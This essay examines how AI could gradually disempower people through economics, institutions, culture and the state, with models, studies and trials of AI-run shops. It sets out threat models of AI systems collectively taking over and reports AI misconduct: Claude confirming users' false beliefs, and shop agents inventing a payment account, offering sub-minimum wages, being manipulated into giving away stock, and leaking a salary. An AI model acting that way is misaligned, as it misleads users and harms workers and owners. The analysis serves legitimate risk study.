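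The takeover he fears in 2026 would come from many AI systems acting together, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. He still disagrees with Critch about the cause, which he traces to misaligned systems, but his proposals have moved closer to Critch's. They include shared safety standards, international coordination and slower development, all of which require companies and governments to make the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's scenario never manage to reach.

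## How quickly firms that ignore human needs would gain share

If boards and governments never reach such an agreement, much depends on how fast companies that spend nothing on people outgrow companies that do. Governments would probably notice a shift that took a century and could change the rules in time, but they might not manage it in five years. Critch and Christiano argued about this in 2021. Christiano estimated that if he saved 95% of his income and the average was 99%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. He thought pure accumulators do win, but "very, very slowly".

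### Saving rates and growth

A simple model can check his estimate. Suppose everybody earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested. A fortune whose owner reinvests half the income then doubles once in the time that a fortune whose owner reinvests everything doubles twice. In general, when rivals who save at rate *S* have grown by a factor *G*, someone who saves at rate *s* has grown by *G*^(*s*/*S*). As long as this person is a small part of the economy, the fraction of the original share they keep is

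*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

In Christiano's example the exponent is 0.95/0.99 − 1, or about −0.04, so he would keep about 69% of his share, more than the "about half" he estimated. At these saving rates, he would lose half only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold.

The gap in saving rates could be much wider. Christiano puts the world's saving rate at about 25% of income, while a firm with no interest in people might reinvest nearly everything. If the two rates are 25% and 100%, the exponent is −0.75, and after 10,000-fold growth the slower saver keeps 0.1% of its original share. The table gives the share kept in these two cases and one in between.

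| Saving rate against rivals' rate | Rivals grow 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% against 99% | 97% | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 50% against 100% | 71% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% against 100% | 59% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

So the disagreement depends on the size of the gap and on how much growth happens before anyone reacts. If the rivals' wealth grows by 5% a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 189 years. If their wealth doubles every year, it takes about 13. If a government needed five years to respond, the 25% savers would by then have kept 83% of their share in the slow case and only 7% in the fast one.

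Christiano had a good reason to expect a narrow gap. Keeping people safe at today's quality of life costs a roughly fixed amount, which becomes a tiny fraction of income as the economy grows. If people spend 75% of their income at first and the same dollar amount as their income rises, they would always keep at least a quarter of their original share, however large the economy became, instead of the 0.1% in the table. But this works only if they have income from wealth and the things they need don't become more expensive.

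The model also describes a future economy better than the present one. *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains that people who accumulate capital today drive down their own returns, because each worker can use only so many tools. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and those who persistently save more pull further ahead. Until then, the table overstates how fast heavy savers gain share.

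### Taxes, war and the very long run

Christiano added that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than is needed to offset a small gap in saving rates. In his example, two equally rich groups save 99% and 95% of their income. The thriftier group would have to give the other only about €2 of every €100 it earns for both groups' wealth to grow equally fast. With saving rates of 100% and 25%, it would have to give €60.

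Low-tax countries could undermine such transfers, much as lax ones undermine regulation in version 1c of Critch's story, but Christiano expected them to win out even more slowly than the thrifty do. How slowly also depends on the growth rate. Trammell considers two countries that start with equal capital. One then raises its tax, and investors send all their new money to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year.

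Christiano thought both processes were slow compared with how quickly wars take people's property. A war that cost a group half its wealth would do as much damage as 28-million-fold growth at the saving rates he assumed. He thought the more obvious ways for this competition to cause harm were war between blocs with different saving rates and a race into space without secure property rights. Critch agreed that such a war was a concern.

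For the very long run, Christiano relied on an argument by Shulman about two civilisations that colonise space from neighbouring stars. One wants only to expand, while the other wants to fill its star systems with happy people. Shulman argued that the second can expand at nearly full speed and turn to happiness only after it has reached the most distant galaxies. Its probes would have to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth and leave them about a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race would end before such a small handicap became ruinous.

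Shulman's estimate applies to probes with nobody on board. People who are alive during an economic race can't postpone eating until it is over, so the estimate doesn't settle how much of a competitive disadvantage meeting their needs would be in the first decades.

### Critch's early advantage

Critch accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, when several groups have powerful AI and "fairly myopic/nihilistic" ones could quickly outcompete the rest. Christiano asked what advantage those groups would have, since people who care about human welfare can also invest now to have influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for such people to gain influence will often be to copy the ruthless firms or invest in them, and that each step would be too small to alarm a regulator.

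Christiano still wanted to know why the ruthless firms would be ahead. Critch thought that the production-minded parts of rival cultures would cooperate unusually well with each other because they all want something simple. Christiano doubted this, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them.

The savings model assumes that everybody earns the same return, but companies whose boards drop their check-ins may earn more on every euro they invest. Suppose a careful company earns 20% a year and a careless one 30%, and both reinvest everything. After ten years the careful company has grown 6.2-fold and its rival 13.8-fold, so if they started out the same size, the careful company is now 45% as large as its rival. That is roughly the loss Christiano estimated, but it comes after 14-fold growth instead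 of 10,000-fold.

These returns are invented, and in their exchange Critch gave no figure for the real advantage. The gap keeps growing only while the advantage lasts. If the careful company matched its rival's returns after two years, it would stay about 15% smaller than its rival. An early lead of that size is dangerous mainly if the leader uses it to do something others can't reverse, such as getting a government to abolish the rules the careful company was following.

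### When machines bid for land and energy

Losing share doesn't necessarily make anyone poor. After 10,000-fold growth, the person who saved 25% is still ten times richer than at the start. Share matters most for things that nobody can make more of, because their price depends on what everyone else can pay.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which nearly everyone dies, describes one where covering fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than farming them in region after region. Food runs short, fewer and fewer people can afford to eat, and most of those who remain starve within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide.

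Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds 30 people. If a solar company offers €3,000 a year for it, a farmer who wants to keep the field has to charge each person another €100 a year. If the offer is €300,000, the extra charge is €10,000 each. AI-run firms would have to bid enormous sums before most people in rich countries went hungry, but people who live on a few hundred euros a year would be in trouble at much lower bids.

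Wages determine whether people could keep up with rising prices. The argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, starts from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

Here *L* is labour, including AI systems that can do any human job, *K* is machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and machines both grow *m*-fold while land stays fixed, each worker has less land, and wages are multiplied by *m*^(−*c*).

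The exponent *c* is also the share of income that goes to landowners. Trammell puts the share for natural resources at about 5% of world income today. At that value, a thousandfold increase in labour and machines lowers wages by only 29%, and technology would have to improve by just 41% to offset this. If the share were 30%, wages would fall by 87%, and technology would have to improve eightfold. Trammell expects the share to stay low for a long time but says it would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. The danger therefore grows late in the process, as land runs out.

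An Epoch AI article argues that technology must eventually stop improving, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages would then sink towards the lowest cost of keeping a worker going. When all workers are human, starvation puts a floor under wages, because a shrinking workforce becomes more valuable. AI workers remove that floor if they need less energy than a person does. The author guesses, rather than calculates, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125, but expects technology to hold wages up for years after such AI arrives.

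People might get little warning from their wages. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, says that automation probably raises wages up to some threshold and then makes them collapse. Before the threshold, people's pay would be rising, so it would be hard to persuade them that they need protection.

### Who owns the scarce resources

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a more optimistic result about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work if it has enough computing power. Nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them, so if the computing needed for an hour of bookkeeping costs €15, a bookkeeper earns at most €15 an hour. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Yet wages as a whole never fall below their level before AI, because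 a group of workers could always leave and produce things the old way. In an efficient economy they would gain nothing by leaving, so they must earn at least as much by staying.

The proof covers an economy in which computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the workers who leave have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But combined income can rise while some people lose. A farmer who owns her fields can go on growing food or rent them to a solar company for more than she earned before, while a tenant next door has to leave when the rent goes up and gets none of the gain.

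*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a model with more kinds of scarce goods and finds that automation doesn't always make land more expensive. People in the model want land, machine-made goods and a basic resource, which they can either use directly or turn into machine-made goods. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource and people value it as much as land. If manufacturing uses 40 units, people use the other 60 directly, and total land rents are worth 60 units. If automation makes goods so cheap that people soon have all they want, manufacturing might use only 10 units, and rents would rise to 90. But if people buy so many more of the cheaper goods that manufacturing uses 60 units, rents fall to 40.

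Song relied heavily on AI tools, including for the algebra, and tested the theory only on synthetic numbers, though the rent result is easy to check by hand. A more serious limit for Critch's scenario is that the model treats land as something people enjoy but factories don't need. Song's result therefore can't rule out the bidding war over farmland, in which machines themselves compete for the land.

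The model is more useful for working out who gets to use the land. Each person's share of land use is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, a group that has 5% of other purchasing power and owns no land gets to use 2.5% of the land. If it owned 80% of the land, it would get to use 42.5%.

Many people own very little. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and the poorest half own 1% of the listed shares that American households hold, while the richest 1% own 54%. Half of the poorest half's wealth is in property, usually their own homes. But a cheap house can't help make robots or energy, even though the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, so higher resource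 prices would enrich many people who don't live there.

In a comment on Trammell's essay, someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital. The commenter argued that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, that AI systems would know more about these than people do, and that the human share of capital could shrink to roughly nothing. Trammell assumes that everyone can buy good investment advice from AI, so the objection matters most if the AI giving the advice also competes with the people it advises.

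Even with honest advice, an owner can lose a stake by spending it. Today, someone who sells the family farm and wastes the money can still get a job, and so can their children. In a fully automated economy, Trammell writes, a family could hardly ever recover from such spending, because it could no longer catch up by earning wages.

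## How institutions stop depending on people

A family that no longer earns wages also loses the power to strike. Today, companies need people's labour and governments need their taxes, so both have practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of why institutions serve people, and that AI could remove it. Their argument, published as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements.

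### Control and dependence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways institutions stay aligned with people, where "aligned" broadly means satisfying what humans want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate steering, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for human work and thought.

Suppose a company runs a mine in a remote valley. It pays for a clinic because sick miners can't dig and good ones won't move to a town without a doctor. The residents also elect a council, which taxes wages to pay for a school. The school comes from the residents' explicit control through voting, and the clinic from the company's need for workers. If machines replace the miners, the company no longer has a reason to pay for the clinic, and the council has no wages to tax. The council could tax the mine instead, unless the company persuades the national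 government to forbid it. The residents' explicit control has weakened even though the voting rules haven't changed.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, there is no past case of its complete disappearance to study.

Workers benefit from an employer's need for them only if they can refuse, leave or organise. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved but still treated them brutally. The argument that dependence protects people therefore applies best to societies where people already have those freedoms.

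Large companies and bureaucracies ignored people's wishes long before AI. But they have always needed employees willing to carry out their decisions, and employees can leak documents, work slowly or resign. An AI system that did the same work exactly as its principal wished would remove that limit.

### Work and purchases

People supply the economy with labour and decisions, and their purchases influence what companies make. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to take over the labour and many of the decisions, because AI will be cheaper and faster, and companies that don't adopt it will lose business. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances. They have an interest in making their products sound powerful, though this prediction also invites regulation.

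People who lose their wages also lose some of their influence as customers. When shoppers buy fewer sugary drinks, manufacturers make fewer. Consumer demand also indirectly affects a steelmaker that sells only to carmakers, because people buy the cars. If automated firms bought most of what other automated firms made, people's tastes would have little effect on what the economy produced.

Relative disempowerment in the economy means people's share of influence shrinks, even if their incomes rise. This happened to the heavy spender in the savings model, who still grew richer. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer get what they need, for example because machines have outbid farmers for land.

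Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do. An online casino earns a lot from customers who can't stop gambling. Some of its employees may refuse to design offers for addicts, and the others can only work so many hours. An AI system could write each addict a new offer every night.

Most of this would be slow to show up in employment figures. People can keep their jobs while software takes over their decisions, and Korinek expects wages to rise before they collapse. Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Counting the firms that use AI treats a bakery that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets software approve every loan. A more informative measure would be how much an institution would lose if people stopped working for it for a month.

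### Culture, and what people ask a chatbot

Culture consists of the beliefs, stories and habits that people pass on to each other. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI could displace people from it. AI systems can write songs and articles more cheaply than people can. Recommendation software already chooses much of what people see and may come to choose more. People can also talk through their opinions with a chatbot instead of a friend, and so stop forming their values with other people. Each step is convenient for users and profitable for suppliers, so it can happen even if nobody wants a culture without human influence.

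Sahoo points out that harmful beliefs and practices have tended to disappear when they undermined the communities that sustained them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. An idea that AI systems kept repeating could continue to spread no matter how badly it served the people who believed it.

In the milder outcome, people would have plenty of films, music and conversation but little say in which ideas spread. In the worse one, the ideas that spread would leave people unable to look after themselves or defend their interests. Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because people may not notice the loss, as they would if they couldn't find work. A culture that changes what people want can leave them content with the change. This makes the theory hard to test, because a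 survey that finds people content doesn't count against it. Better evidence would be whether people later regret what they did.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regret and other signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. This is much narrower than a lasting loss of influence over the world, and a single conversation can cause it. For example, a man might let Claude write a message to his ex-wife, send it unchanged and then realise that he doesn't believe what he sent. Sharma and colleagues don't count every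 lost skill, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants.

A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of risk. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test, because two raters picking levels at random would be that close in 10 cases out of 16.

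The most common severe risk was that Claude would distort a user's view of reality. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude tended to agree too eagerly with what users already believed, for instance by confirming that their relatives or the police were plotting against them. It rarely invented falsehoods. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use.

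Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

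They then studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially from about June 2025. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, although ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values. Training models on such ratings could therefore teach them to flatter users in harmful ways. In a test with 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour, one of Anthropic's reward models did not encourage it much, but did not discourage it either.

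The rise may be partly due to a change in who rates conversations, or to users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, examines each conversation separately, and doesn't compare the chatbot's advice with advice from friends, newspapers or horoscopes. It can't show that people are losing influence over culture, let alone permanently.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI agents compete with people directly, people with AI assistants will compete with people without them. If the assisted teams win and their work expresses values that their members don't hold, culture and the economy could drift away from human values while humans still do the work. The conversations don't test this idea because they don't show which teams win.

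### Taxes, soldiers and oil

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of the elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots that did whatever the plotters ordered would have attacked. Robots built to obey the constitution might have refused more reliably than soldiers, so the effect of automating an army depends heavily on what it is built to obey.

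Governments may automate because software can process benefit claims quickly, or because they fear falling behind a rival whose weapons react faster. Automation would also weaken citizens' bargaining power. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, including €60 billion from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A general strike that stops those taxes for a month costs the government €5 billion, or 5% of its yearly revenue, not counting damage to the rest of the economy. Now suppose AI-run firms raise total revenue to €400 billion while taxes from workers fall to €12 billion. The same strike costs €1 billion, or 0.25%. The government could afford to be much more generous to its citizens, but a strike would put less pressure on it to do so.

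In relative disempowerment, citizens might live comfortably under an efficient administration they couldn't influence. In absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect or provide for them, and they couldn't force it to.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future with states that live on oil. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* summarises their argument, which they call the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. An oil field can bring in a lot of money with few workers, so a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Drago and Laine worry that AI could make every industry resemble oil, because owners could produce wealth by renting AI workers. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little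 political power, which is close to relative disempowerment.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need people to run their hospitals, build their cities and serve in their armies. The Gulf states rely on millions of foreign workers, many of whom have few rights, which shows that a state can need people without having to listen to them. A state with capable enough AI might not need citizens or foreign workers.

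In other respects the comparison with the resource curse is too gloomy. The curse is a hypothesized tendency, and it is hard to tell how much of the pattern oil causes, since bad government may itself leave a country dependent on oil by keeping other industries from developing. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and later put much of the money into a public fund. Countries with strong institutions might handle income from AI equally well. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not much evidence about whether one could survive without needing its people's labour.

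Producers also have to extract oil where it lies, while a company can move much of its AI work to data centres abroad. A government that taxed AI work heavily might therefore lose it to another country more easily than Norway could lose its oil.

### How a loss in one area spreads

People often use one institution to correct another. If companies pay too little, workers can vote for a higher minimum wage, and if a government ignores them, they can strike or support a newspaper that exposes it. But these remedies weaken together. Unemployed people have less money to give to a party or a newspaper, while a richer company can spend more on influencing the law, and laws that favour it make it richer still. Sahoo adds that people judge politicians and companies by values they get from their culture, so a change in culture can make them less inclined to correct either.

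Losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other without running out of control. As an invented example, suppose people start with 100 points of each, and automation takes away 10 economic points. If each point lost in one area leads to the loss of half a point in the other, people lose 5 political points, then another 2.5 economic points, and so on. The economic loss levels off at about 13 points. If each lost point leads to the loss of 0.9 points in the other area, the economic loss reaches about 53. If it leads to the loss of a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

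Nobody has measured these rates for a real society, and they could change, for example if people notice the first losses and fight back. Suppose the rate is 0.9, but alarmed voters win back half a point of political influence for each economic point lost. Each economic point lost then reduces political influence by 0.4 points instead of 0.9, and the total economic loss falls from about 53 points to about 16.

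### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance. He says that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and that they treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as they have during earlier technological changes.

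His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. He accepts that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived, but thinks resistance to AI may be stronger because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, which was partly over AI.

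The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, which supports Jedlička's claim that people can redirect a technology. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the strike depended on studios still needing writers. British workers gained the vote and legal trade unions in the decades after the Luddites' defeat, when factories still needed many workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. More people may have reason to resist later, but they would have less labor to withhold.

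*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which people don't resist in time. Automation at first improves their lives, most of the workers it displaces get generous severance or find other work, and AI produces entertainment that people love. By the time the pattern is obvious, shutting the systems down would make the economy collapse. Agreements between countries to limit automation fail for much the same reason as in version 1c of the production web. The scenario shows how opposition could fail to form, but gives no evidence that this is likelier than the conflicts Jedlička expects. It also depends on most people sharing in the gains early on, since people who lose their jobs without compensation have good reason to revolt.

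Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. He finds their worst case extreme because it compares people to "cattle in an industrial farm". The assumption about security forces is plausible once AI can replace soldiers and police, but it doesn't explain why people wouldn't stop the purchase of such forces while they still could.

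Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union, with its stronger social security and workers' rights, might absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's Communist Party can exert tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Some societies might therefore slow or reverse the process, and others could copy them. Competition between countries would make this harder, but how much harder depends on how quickly the less cautious countries pulled ahead.

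Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A government might suppress a revolt and be stronger afterwards, and he says events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His objection therefore casts more doubt on the prediction of a smooth decline than on the predicted outcome. He also argues that a forecast can be self-defeating if it mobilises enough people. The attention that gradual disempowerment had received by October 2026 could be a small example, although news coverage doesn't necessarily lead to legislation.

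Other critics accept that people may hand over decisions but doubt that this would be a disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the outcomes it discusses are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to let aligned AI make decisions could be a grave mistake. A better adviser can also give people more control over their lives. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be more likely to live the way she wants than one who treats herself. But the patient can change doctors, while employees of an AI-run firm may not be able to change its management.

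The same critic asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. The answer depends on when it would become too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful criterion. People must have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. A hospital that lets software plan its shifts can go back to human planners if some of its staff still know how to do the job. If none do, it could train new ones, as long as it could keep treating patients in the meantime. An entire economy might not be able to do the same, because people would need food, electricity and medicine while they relearned how to produce them.

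The post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* includes the claim that current technical plans for AI safety are necessary but wouldn't be enough even if they fully succeeded. A commenter raised a more technical objection, that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible system, in the usual sense, lets people correct it or shut it down, so they could change course whenever they noticed a problem.

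Corrigibility would help a great deal if AI systems obeyed the people who noticed the problem. But companies and governments develop and run most AI systems, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these institutions may serve people less faithfully once they no longer need them. In the mining town, the company's machines could stop the moment its managers told them to, and the residents would still have no clinic. Corrigibility would help the residents only if they, or a government that listened to them, could tell the managers what to do.

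## When AI-run firms could operate without people

Once machines dug its ore, the mining company in the valley could close its clinic. It would still rely on people elsewhere to build and repair the machines and generate their electricity. AI-run firms could do without people altogether only if, together, they could replace everything they used up, including worn-out machines and failed computer chips.

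In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, most companies in the production web replace all their workers with software and robots. Even then, the whole web would depend on people if one company with human staff made a part that all the others needed.

### What each industry uses up

Economists study this kind of dependence with an input-output table, which lists how much of each product an industry uses to make one unit of its own product. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and governments still publish such tables. The tables are useful because industries supply each other. For example, making more steel takes more electricity, and generating more electricity takes more steel for pylons and turbines.

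Suppose a network of firms makes only machines and energy, and people do the work. All the numbers here are invented.

| To make one unit of | Machines used up | Energy used up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Energy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the network makes 100 units of machines and 50 of energy, it uses up 40 units of machines (30 + 10) and 45 of energy (40 + 5). That leaves 60 units of machines and 5 of energy, which it can sell to pay its workers.

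Now suppose robots replace the workers. Robots wear out, so every unit of either good uses up *x* extra units of machines. If *x* is 0.2, the same output uses up 70 units of machines instead of 40, which leaves 30 units, and the network can carry on without people. If *x* is 0.5, the network uses up 115 units of machines to make 100. Cutting energy production to 45 units, barely enough for the network's own needs, lowers machine use only to 111.5 units. The network would have to buy machines from factories that people run, or shrink.

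To find the threshold, call the output of machines *M* and the output of energy *E*. The network makes more energy than it uses if 0.9*E* is greater than 0.4*M*, and more machines than it uses if (0.7 − *x*)*M* is greater than (0.2 + *x*)*E*. Some mix of the two goods satisfies both conditions only if

(0.7 − *x*)(0.9) > (0.2 + *x*)(0.4)

This simplifies to 0.55 > 1.3*x*, so the network works only if *x* is below about 0.42. At *x* = 0.5, the left side of the original inequality is 0.18 and the right side is 0.28, so the network fails. At *x* = 0.2, the two sides are 0.45 and 0.16, so it works.

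A network just below the threshold could survive without people but would hardly grow. If it reinvested everything in the best mix of the two goods, it could expand by about 34% in each round of production at *x* = 0.2, but by less than 3% at *x* = 0.4. Firms that kept their workers could outgrow it if wages were low enough. Competition would therefore push firms to do without people only once robots cost less than the workers they replaced. For some jobs, that could be long after firms became able to operate without people.

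The example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because "machines" covers everything from lorries to microscopes. A network that lacked one essential item would not be self-sufficient, even if that item made up a tiny part of its costs. The shortage might not become obvious for years. If 10% of the network's remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, 53% would still work after six years.

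### What a real network would have to replace

Chips would probably be the hardest thing for AI-run firms to make without people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It relies on specialised suppliers for parts, and its engineers install and maintain the machines in customers' factories. A self-sufficient network of AI-run firms would have to do the work of all these people, or make good enough chips with simpler equipment.

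Automation in mining and transport has gone furthest in repetitive work. Driverless lorries carry ore at some Australian mines, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people repair both. Power stations need few staff on an ordinary day and many more when a turbine fails or a storm brings down the lines. Repair is difficult to automate because faults often differ. A network that couldn't repair its machines would have to replace them more often, which would raise *x*.

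A test in Shanghai in November 2026 suggests that robots are still far from handling the unexpected. G4Food's *Roboți umanoizi testați 24 de ore într-un magazin din China* (2026) reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT put six wheeled humanoid robots to work in an open convenience store for 24 hours. They served customers, made coffee and restocked shelves, completing 1,730 tasks, about one per robot every five minutes. Four of the six passed the company's evaluation. The cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin blocking its usual route, left the shop and couldn't find its way back. The shelf-stocking robot didn't consistently refill the shelves as customers emptied them.

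These are AGIBOT's own figures from a publicity event it livestreamed. They don't include how quickly the robots wear out or how much work people did to keep them going, which matter most for *x*.

### Shops with an AI manager

Trials of AI-run businesses mostly test whether an AI agent can manage a business while people do the physical work, which is easier than operating without people. Andon Labs tests agents on a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real version that the two companies ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose what to sell from a small fridge, set prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and posed as its wholesaler.

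Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic thought that better tools and more capable models would fix many of these faults.

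A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, largely supported this. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had better software for researching products. The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

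Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In a company staffed by copies of one model, a manager may be a poor check on its subordinates. An agent with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful.

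People also kept the agents within the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to lock in a price for January onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support, and it never let Claudius pay for purchases without a person's involvement.

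The customers inside Anthropic were mostly playing and eventually grew tired of it. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage when Anthropic let them test a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. An automated firm that could be manipulated into giving away its goods wouldn't last long among competitors with a motive to do so.

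### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to make it profitable. Luna, which runs on Claude, chooses the stock, sets prices, interviews applicants and plans shifts. Three people unlock the shop, fill the shelves and watch for thieves. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months Luna had a little over $60,000 left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much.

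These figures probably leave out some of the shop's costs. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI together come to $57,500. If the takings went back into the account, the shop spent just under $60,000 in all, which leaves almost nothing for stock and three people's wages. Andon Labs presumably pays some bills separately, so the shop's true losses would be larger than its balance suggests.

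Luna was also an unusually lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report. It also posted an employee's salary in a channel that colleagues could read. One employee, Kaia Rivera, said that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things and that "You can't have an AI boss with no humans."

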